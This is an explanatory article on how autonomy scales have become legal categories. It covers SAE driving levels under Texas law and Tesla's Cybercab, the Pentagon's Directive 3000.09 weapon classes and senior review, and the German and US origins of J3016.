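# Autonomy levels as legal categories for vehicles, weapons, drones and AI agents

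## Levels of automation and what a law does with them

Autonomy levels are steps on a scale that ranks machines by how much they do without a person. Engineers began drawing up such scales in the 1970s to describe how an operator and a computer divide a job. Lawmakers and armed forces later built similar categories into their rules. Some US states base permit requirements on the driving levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. These levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). The Pentagon requires senior officials to review certain weapons that it classes as autonomous. Drone regulators have mostly assigned duties to a remote pilot and based them on the risk of the flight.

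Texas law applies driving levels directly. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which passed in 2025, a company needs state authorization to run a vehicle capable of Level 4 or Level 5 commercially without a human driver. In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a taxi that, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026), leaves riders no means of taking control in an emergency. Tesla assessed the Cybercab itself and declared it Level 4, as the Chinese motoring column 驾驶美学 (2026) reported in *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？*. Tesla also classes its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software as Level 2, at which the driver must watch the road throughout, so the cars it sells to consumers with that software need no such authorization.

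### Where levels came from

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could search for, recover and handle objects on the seabed remotely. Nobody could then build a robot that did this alone, so the practical interest was in systems where an operator gave orders and a computer worked unaided for short stretches. In one system then being developed at MIT, an operator recorded a routine for unscrewing a nut, let the computer run it, and could take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Sheridan and Verplank described such divisions of labour in ten steps, summarised below from their later, standard wording.

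| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
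| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

People debating weapons later reduced this range to three phrases. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action (step 5), *on the loop* if they can watch and intervene (step 6 is the nearest match), and *out of the loop* if they can do neither (step 10). Steps 7 to 9 fit these phrases badly, because someone who learns of an action afterwards may still be able to stop the next one. Whether that counts as supervision depends on how much damage the first action did.

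The ten steps also combine several kinds of work. Most of them describe who chooses and who acts, and none records how much information the computer gathered and interpreted beforehand. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work.

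A missile-defence battery shows what the four grades add to the ten-step scale. Its radar and software may detect and classify an incoming object without help, leave the decision to fire to an officer, and then guide the interceptor automatically. The battery therefore grades high on detection, classification and guidance, but low on decision. On the ten-step scale it would probably be at step 5, since a person approves the shot. That rating is accurate, but it doesn't show how much the officer depends on information the computer has assembled. If the computer classifies the object wrongly, the officer's approval may be a very weak safeguard.

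### One number or several

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, took the separation further. From 2003 it ran workshops on an autonomy framework for unmanned systems, and people from more than 20 government organizations attended the first. The framework, set out in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), scores a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from people.

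Each axis rests on more detailed measures. For human independence these include the share of mission time during which an operator intervenes, the share of the plan that a person wrote in advance, and the kind of order the operator gives, from a whole mission down to the movement of a single motor. For the environment, Huang and colleagues proposed a ratio:

environmental complexity = choices open to the robot ÷ choices that would meet the objective

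The ratio of possible headings to acceptable ones is 1 in a flat, empty field, where every direction is acceptable. If a robot can take eight headings and only two avoid the rubble, the ratio is 4. If no heading works, it is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard a route is to travel. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble may each allow only one way forward, but the tunnel is much harder to get through, so Huang and colleagues added a separate grade for difficulty.

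They argued against a single score with the example of a washing machine. It needs nobody during a wash cycle, so on human independence alone it would rank among the most autonomous machines. But its task is simple and its environment is a closed drum. Suppose it scores 10 out of 10 for independence and 1 each for mission and environment. The average is 4. A search robot that an operator steers through a collapsed building might score 2 for independence, 3 for mission and 7 for environment, which also averages 4. These scores are invented, but they show that averaging can give very different machines the same score, even when any sensible safety rule would treat them differently.

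Huang and colleagues accepted that users could average the axes into one index, but thought the result was probably over-simplified. In some cases, they thought the lower score should govern instead of the average. For example, a vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out a complex mission by itself, however good its tactics. By 2007 the group had replaced "levels of autonomy" with "contextual autonomous capability" as the name of its central concept.

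The ALFUS axes overlap, since a mission's difficulty depends partly on where it takes place. The group had not defined scales for several measures. It also left open whether scores are absolute or relative to a type of machine, asking whether a fully independent ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully independent robot. "Level 4" is far easier to put in a statute than an ALFUS score, because a legislator could hardly write a permit rule based on ALFUS without first settling the weights.

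### The objection that levels mislead

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels is in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). A task force of advisers to the Secretary of Defense reviewed many department-funded studies of levels, called them "counter-productive", and recommended that the department abandon levels.

The task force's main complaint was that levels direct attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. Program managers had turned Sheridan's descriptions into development roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. The task force said that engineers who followed these roadmaps added functions to the machine and neglected the displays and tools that help operators learn what it is doing. The resulting systems performed badly in unexpected situations, and the services had to compensate with extra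 staff. Competing definitions had also confused developers, acquisition officers, operators and commanders, and the services had spent time and money trying to reconcile them.

The task force also argued that levels misdescribe the machines, because one system carries out many functions at once, and a person may have to approve some of them while the computer handles others alone. An armed drone can fly between waypoints unaided while a crew member authorizes every weapon release. It is then at two levels at once, and the division of work between crew and computer may change when it lands.

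This evidence came from reviewing studies and observing the services. It shows that officials saw these problems, but it doesn't measure how much levels contributed to them. Later research gives the objection some support. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber about such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Defenders of levels can reply that lawyers and the public need a shared vocabulary, whatever designers need. A company has to know before it launches a product whether a rule covers it, and a buyer has to know whether to keep watching the road. Standard terms were one of the stated aims of ALFUS. The teaching page *Autonomy levels* on roboticlab.eu gives as one reason for keeping levels that different regulations could apply at different levels. The Defense Science Board conceded part of this when it said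 that Sheridan's taxonomy had been meant as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment, and that the mistake was using it as a specification. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

The reply works when levels are only descriptive terms, but it is weaker when they are legal categories, because a permit usually covers a machine for years, while the level descriptions were written to apply at a single moment. A legislator who gives the armed drone a single level has to choose which of its functions determines that level.

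### Capability, design intent and use

Much confusion about levels also arises because a level can describe what a system can do, what its maker says it is meant to do, or how someone is using it. These often differ. A car may be able to drive for an hour on a motorway without help (capability), its manual may require the driver to supervise at all times (design intent), and the driver may be asleep (use).

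Lawmakers have based rules on capability, design intent and use. The Texas Legislature wrote capability into its definition of an automated motor vehicle, one "capable of being operated with Level 4 automation or Level 5 automation". Pentagon policy uses design intent, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Rules that depend on where a drone flies, and over whom, are based on use.

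Whether a law classifies a system by capability, design intent or use affects what each side has to prove. Engineers can test capability, but the result depends on the test conditions and may change overnight with a software update. Design intent is easy to find in manuals and marketing, and it gives engineers a fixed target. Because the maker writes the description, design intent is also the basis most open to gaming, which means choosing a label, design or description to avoid a duty while the system does much the same thing. Use is closest to the harm that regulators worry about, but it varies from one trip to the next, and often the only evidence is in logs that the company holds.

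People may use a system differently than its designers intended, even when the designers acted in good faith. The Defense Science Board found, with some admiration, that troops had often used unmanned systems in ways their engineers never anticipated. Huang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they defined unmanned systems, because a vehicle that can run with or without a crew counts as unmanned only when it runs without one.

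### From a taxonomy to a legal category

A taxonomy of machines has no legal consequences by itself. To attach duties to it, a legislator has to define the categories and decide what triggers a duty, who bears it, who assigns a machine to a category, and what evidence can prove that assignment wrong. The Texas law shows what each of these involves.

A legal definition has to settle borderline cases. Texas law used to define an automated driving system as one that performs the whole driving task without human supervision and also handles the fallback, which means taking over or stopping safely when the system fails. The 2025 act replaced both conditions with a reference to Levels 3, 4 and 5. This brought in Level 3, at which a person still has to take over when the system alerts them.

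The **legal trigger** is the fact that makes a duty, permit or ban apply, and it is usually narrower than the definition. In a floor amendment to the bill, the Texas Legislature required authorization for anyone who carries goods or passengers commercially on a public road without a human driver. Texas defines the vehicle by what it can do, but the permit requirement depends on how the vehicle is used, so a Level 4 car with a driver at the wheel would not need authorization.

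Traffic law normally holds the driver responsible, but a driverless taxi has no driver, so Texas makes an "authorization holder" responsible instead. The holder's duties include carrying liability insurance and providing a plan that explains to police and fire crews how to deal with the vehicle, according to the Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026).

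In Texas, the company makes the first judgment about whether its vehicle belongs in the legal category. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* has applicants certify that they meet the requirements, and the authorization does not expire. US carmakers normally self-certify that they meet federal safety standards too, so Tesla received no special treatment. Nevada regulators make more of the decision themselves. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) voted on applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to sell rides in "fully autonomous vehicles" in Clark County. It capped the fleets at 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for the others, which limits the damage if the label turns out to be wrong.

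If nobody can disprove a vehicle's automation level, that level is only the company's claim. Texas requires a recording device from which investigators can retrieve information after a collision, and the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a review of about 1,000 Cybercab-related vehicles after the Austin launch, according to 驾驶美学, and had found no breach by early December. That review concerns federal safety standards, including Tesla's grounds for treating some of them as inapplicable, so a Cybercab could pass it without anyone testing the claim that the vehicle is Level 4.

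Crash data have a similar limit. A recorder can establish what the vehicle did in one collision, but not whether the system performs as its level describes across all the conditions it was designed for. Claims to a lower level are even harder to check. A company that calls its product Level 2 has no reason to apply for a driverless permit, so it certifies nothing to the state, and a regulator who doubts the label has to find evidence without an application to start from.

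## The Pentagon's weapon categories, 2012 to 2023

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by autonomy in Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds only the department. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary, signed the first version on November 21, 2012. At the time, no other country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, unless an exemption applies, in addition to the checks that every weapon goes through. A semi-autonomous weapon needs only those checks.

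### Two approaches from the same week

The Pentagon wrote the directive mainly as a safety measure. The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", in which a weapon damages people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. These failures include software errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and operator mistakes. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting group, said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive gave the department a process for reviewing weapons but no overarching policy on autonomy and human control.

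Two days before Carter signed the directive, *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding human intentions. It also argued that holding a commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for an attack the robot launched by itself would be hard and arguably unfair.

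*Losing Humanity* applied the three loop phrases to robotic weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's classes as follows.

| Position of the human | Definition in *Losing Humanity* | Matching Pentagon class |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon selects targets and applies force only on a human command | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The weapon does both while an operator oversees it and can override it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
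| Out of the loop | The weapon does both without human input | Autonomous |

The Pentagon's categories only loosely match those of Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person nominally supervised it but had too little real control to matter. The Pentagon considers only whether the weapon is designed to let operators intervene. Its semi-autonomous class also includes missiles that nobody can call back after launch, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "in the loop".

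### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) currently defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subclass designed to let an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

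The classes differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide itself to impact, as long as a person decides what to attack. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen explained that navigation does not affect the class. A hypersonic missile that adjusts its own flight path is no closer to being an autonomous weapon than one on a fixed course. Machine learning does not affect the class either, since software without it can also select targets.

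The semi-autonomous definition rests on design intent, whereas "can select" in the autonomous definition describes capability. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch and may home in on a different tank from the one the operator intended. On capability alone, such a missile could count as autonomous. The department nevertheless classes it as semi-autonomous if tactics and training "maximize the probability" that the operator's chosen targets are the only ones the seeker can detect when it switches on. The missile's class therefore depends partly on how crews learn to fire it, and does not change if it hits the wrong target.

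Because design intent also determines whether a weapon needs senior review, a developer can avoid the review by describing a munition as attacking only targets that an operator has picked, even if the same hardware and software could pick targets alone. The 2012 directive partly addressed this by requiring commanders to get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that would have needed it. That rule makes a false description riskier, but it relies on commanders to notice when the description doesn't match the weapon.

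### The senior review

In 2012 the three approving officials were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer. All three had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before it was made available for operational use. In a major program, formal development starts at a procurement decision called Milestone B. Research, prototypes and experiments come earlier and need no senior approval. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, lists the belief that they do need it among the myths about the directive.

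Before development, the officials had to satisfy themselves on five points:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment.
- The weapon completes an attack within the time they intend, or else stops or asks for further input.
- Its safeguards limit failures and tampering.
- The developers have a plan for realistic testing.
- Lawyers have done a preliminary review.

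The six checks before fielding covered many of the same subjects but required results instead of plans. Developers had to have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators needed adequate training and controls they could readily understand, and lawyers had to have finished their review.

The Department of Defense exempted three groups of weapons from this process in 2012:

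- **Semi-autonomous weapons.** On an uncrewed vehicle, the design had to prevent the weapon from selecting new targets if it lost contact with its operator.
- **Supervised weapons for local defence.** These could protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle, but could not select humans as targets.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment.** Some forms of electronic attack are the standard example.

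In cases of urgent military need, the three officials could ask the deputy secretary to exempt any other weapon from every requirement of the review except the legal one.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's general rules on testing and design. Some weapons fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and cyber tools. The exclusion of mines is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because a mine explodes under any person or thing that sets it off, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. Horowitz said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber tools and that the department saw no need to add a requirement. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the directive also does not apply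 to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to police and border forces.

### Human judgment and the missing loop

Every weapon under the directive, autonomous or not, must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has not fixed the appropriate level. A US government paper from 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person may assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

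Horowitz illustrates this with an imagined uncrewed aircraft. A commander approves the use of force and sends the aircraft to attack enemy bombers in a war zone, where it launches missiles at bombers as it identifies them. Nobody approves the individual shots, but in Horowitz's account the commander has exercised human judgment and remains responsible for what follows.

On this reading, almost any weapon that a commander knowingly sends into battle involves a human decision. The requirement can be demanding only if reviewers ask whether the commander knew what the weapon would do, where and for how long. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who determines it. That criticism of the wording is fair, although the review does require evidence from tests and training.

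According to Allen, neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop, though many people, including senior officers, have believed otherwise. CSIS gives two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorize an engagement at some point in the decision cycle. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another person, and thought this was well within current policy. Pelini's mistake could have had practical effects, because the directive expressly exempts some of the automated defences that a counter-drone office might want to build.

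Nuclear weapons are an exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use.

Campaigners also misread the policy. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) notes that Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 directive the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The directive banned neither their development nor their use, and its expiry date was a routine feature of Pentagon directives. Some department leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Horowitz would drop phrases such as "human in the loop", because people use them both for an operator watching one weapon and for a commander approving a mission.

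### What changed in 2023

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved a new version on January 25, 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24, by the count of the trade publication Breaking Defense, but kept the basic structure. The main differences are below.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman |
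| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Exempt supervised defence | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms | Also networked weapons sited elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Weapons with an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode | No explicit rule | Review, unless an exemption covers the autonomous use |
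| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Waiver requests | The three officials together; legal review stays | Any one of the listed officials; no stated exception for legal review |
| Help with classification | None | A flowchart and a working group |

A separate paragraph in the 2023 text still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews, so the change to the waiver probably matters less than it seems.

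The 2023 directive barely changed the core definitions. Its drafters replaced "human operator" with "operator", which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats as a substantive change. But the glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" makes little difference to the meaning.

Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, called the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the directive. The definition covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. This rules out an argument that developers could make under the old text, that a weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model was semi-autonomous because its operator had selected a target group.

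The department also made it harder for a weapon to miss the review by accident. Under the old procurement rules, nobody had to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. Programs now have to document their reasons whenever they rely on an exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. Officials who are unsure can consult the flowchart, which takes them through four questions:

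1. Has a previous review already covered the weapon, or does the department intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it a supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or installations against equipment, in a time-critical or saturation attack?
3. Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

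A weapon needs senior review only if the answer to all four questions is no. Otherwise it goes through ordinary procurement. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, made up of officials from the relevant offices, supports the reviewers. It also advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

Other changes loosened the rules. Developers once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, and now need only show "sufficient confidence". Scharre noticed that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on what "defending" means. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval. If it wandered near enemy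 tanks, it could fight them as long as it targeted the tanks, which usually have crews inside, and not people.

The exemption for networked defence raises a similar problem. The 2012 rule required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as people who could, for example, shut it down by hand. Breaking Defense read the new rule as allowing a weapon to fire even when the network is down and nobody is on site. The exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, but the department defines these by their design, so a weapon would not automatically lose the exemption when the link failed.

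### Four weapons under the 2023 text

Applying the 2023 definitions to four weapons shows how much depends on target selection and purpose.

| Weapon | What selects the target | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Software, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt as local defence |
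| Harpy anti-radar drone in autonomous mode | Software | Autonomous | Yes |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks the target | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |

The homing missile is semi-autonomous even though nobody can override it after launch, because a person chose the target aircraft beforehand. A more capable seeker would not by itself change this classification. If the crew instead launched the missile into an area to find any aircraft of a certain type, it would be an autonomous weapon, because a type of aircraft is not a specific target group.

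The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, normally fires under direct human control. Horowitz says an operator can switch it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. In that mode, the gun's software selects the targets. It still needs no senior review, because the exemption covers defending a crewed ship from equipment in this kind of attack. The exemption would not apply if the Navy intended the gun to select people as targets.

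The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is the clearest autonomous weapon of the four. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, according to CSIS, searching for signals that match its library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source and attacks. People choose the area and the kinds of radar, but not the particular radar. The US military would need senior approval to develop or field such a drone. Adding a human supervisor would not exempt it, because it attacks air defences instead of protecting a base or ship. But a supervised version that escorted uncrewed aircraft might count as "defending" them under a reading as broad as Kallenborn's.

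A loitering munition can look much like a Harpy and wait over a battlefield in the same way, even if an operator picks its target. The operator watches its video feed and marks a vehicle, and the munition dives. If the manufacturer later adds a mode in which the munition searches for vehicles by itself, the Department of Defense treats the change as turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one and requires a review. The case is harder if the software can already search alone but the maker doesn't intend anyone to use it that way. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons without modes in which "they are intended to function" autonomously, so the capability alone might not trigger a review.

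### How many weapons have gone through review

No weapon is publicly known to have gone through the Senior Review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", and Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to put one through it. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch and others whether any weapon had been reviewed, saying they could not comment on individual systems. Officials repeatedly refused to give this information later that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

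Allen saw the lack of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was rigorous. It could also mean that programs had not reached formal development. In early 2023, for example, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters, was still experimental. Other programs may have qualified for an exemption or described their weapons as semi-autonomous. Breaking Defense raised the possibility that weapons had received waivers. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing which weapons the Pentagon considered and how it classified them.

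Insiders also disagree about how much the review demands. CSIS calls it "incredibly rigorous", which would give developers a strong reason to keep their weapons out of the autonomous class. Horowitz describes a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should already meet. If he is right, a weapon that avoids the review still gets nearly as much scrutiny, because testing and legal rules apply to it anyway. The review would then mainly make senior officials personally answerable for the decision.

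Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It objects that the department can develop any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people, with senior approval, and can skip that approval in an emergency. It also asked the department to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs review. Under the 2023 text, the organization that wants the weapon largely makes the first judgment, much as Texas leaves it to the company that wants to run driverless cars.

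Congress now requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, along with notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. The reports go to the congressional defence committees, so lawmakers may learn how the Pentagon applies its categories without the public learning it too. The categories may also change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

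## Driving levels enter the law, 2013 to 2021

The driving levels began in a legal study. Around 2010 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, known as BASt, asked a group of engineers and lawyers how far German law would allow cars to drive themselves. To have something definite to assess, the group sorted automated driving by how much was left for the driver to do. SAE International later based its own scale, J3016, largely on this work. By 2021 California was using SAE's levels to decide which vehicles needed a permit, while Germany and the United Nations had based rules on similar divisions without relying on the level numbers.

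### From the German groups to J3016

*Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (English version 2013), by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, describes five groups: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. It illustrates the last three with imaginary motorway systems. A "motorway assistant" steers and controls speed while the driver watches constantly. A "motorway chauffeur" lets the driver stop watching, but the driver has to take over within a certain time when prompted. A "motorway pilot" brakes to a standstill if the driver ignores the prompt. All three work on the same roads and at the same speeds, so they differ mainly in what the driver has to do.

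The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published its own scale in May 2013 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The scale had five levels, from 0 to 4, and the top one covered any car that needs no driver for an entire trip. NHTSA put electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, at Level 1. SAE leaves such systems off its scale because they intervene only briefly and don't change the driver's role.

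SAE published J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), its committee largely adopted the BASt groups and added supporting definitions and a sixth level for a car that can drive anywhere. The 2016 revision kept the names and numbers of the levels but mostly replaced the term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". "Driving mode" meant a type of driving, such as merging or crawling through a traffic jam, and did not cover conditions like weather and light.

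The United States had two scales, NHTSA's and SAE's, until September 2016, when the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted SAE's. The choice had been contested, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, and some people in the industry had taken NHTSA's levels for a rival or joint standard. Under the policy, each manufacturer determined the level of its own system, and NHTSA would tell the manufacturer if it disagreed. The policy was voluntary guidance, so NHTSA's disagreement did not by itself require a manufacturer to change the level.

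### How J3016 defines the levels

A level depends mainly on who performs the dynamic driving task, who provides the fallback, and whether the operational design domain is limited. The **dynamic driving task** is all the real-time steering, speed control and watching of the road, but not choosing a destination. The **fallback** is taking over the driving, or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Those conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, are its **operational design domain**.

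| Level | SAE name | Dynamic driving task | Fallback | Design domain | Nearest BASt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver only |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Limited | Assisted |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Shared: the system steers and controls speed, the driver watches the road | Driver | Limited | Partial |
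| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | A person ready to take over | Limited | High |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Limited | Full |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | Unlimited | None |

At Levels 3 to 5 SAE calls the technology an **automated driving system**. At Levels 1 and 2 it speaks only of "driver support".

The names of the levels can mislead anyone comparing laws. "High automation" means roughly Level 3 in the BASt groups but Level 4 in J3016, and the Department of Transportation used "highly automated vehicle" for Levels 3 to 5. A German statute on highly automated driving may therefore cover different cars from an American document that uses almost the same phrase.

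SAE also warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4, and such shuttles have run for decades. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology. A law that attached heavier duties to higher levels would regulate the shuttle more strictly than the car.

SAE doesn't allow fractional levels either. A system that can pull over by itself when the hard shoulder is clear, but needs a person when it isn't, is still Level 3. Someone who helped write the standard told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there was "no such thing as Level 2-Plus".

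### Why the law turns on Level 3

The ordinary rules for drivers still work at Level 2 because the driver must watch the road, but at Level 3 the driver may look away, and it is no longer obvious whom those rules apply to.

German law at the time required drivers to control their vehicles and pay attention to traffic. Gasser and colleagues concluded that a driver supervising a motorway assistant met both duties, even with the system steering, because the driver could see what was happening and correct it. If the car followed another vehicle too closely, the driver had to intervene.

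The motorway chauffeur is useful only if the driver can stop watching the road, which German law did not allow for. A driver who stopped watching would breach the duty to pay attention, and no human would be doing the things that the traffic code regulates, even if the car obeyed every speed limit and kept its distance. In German law, failing to act can count as a person's conduct only if that person could have decided to act, and someone who has looked away for more than a moment knows too little about the traffic to decide anything.

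US officials also drew the line between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA wrote in 2013 that the main difference between its Levels 2 and 3 was whether the driver had to monitor the road constantly. In 2016, the Department of Transportation separated Levels 0 to 2 from Levels 3 to 5 according to whether the person or the system was primarily responsible for monitoring.

At Level 3, SAE still expects the driver to respond when the system asks for help, and expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks. The driver must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even if the system gives no warning. Gasser and colleagues thought that handing control back to someone who had not been watching could create different kinds of danger from those of partial automation, and called for research on it.

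### What a level describes

SAE's levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. One car may have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 system that parks the car after everyone has got out. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use, or Level 0 if none is on. SAE therefore recommends against the term "autonomous vehicle", which lawmakers in California and elsewhere had already adopted.

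A feature's level also depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing, and tells users what to expect through the owner's manual and other means.

SAE gives three examples of what follows from this. A system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it encounters one road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it throughout.

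Under the prototype example, a company can't lower the level of a driverless prototype by putting an employee behind the wheel. Uber nevertheless relied on having a supervising driver when it disputed California's permit requirement in 2016. The design-intent rule gives much less protection against a company that understates what a finished product is designed to do. SAE says each level lists minimum capabilities, so a feature can do more than Level 2 requires and keep the Level 2 label.

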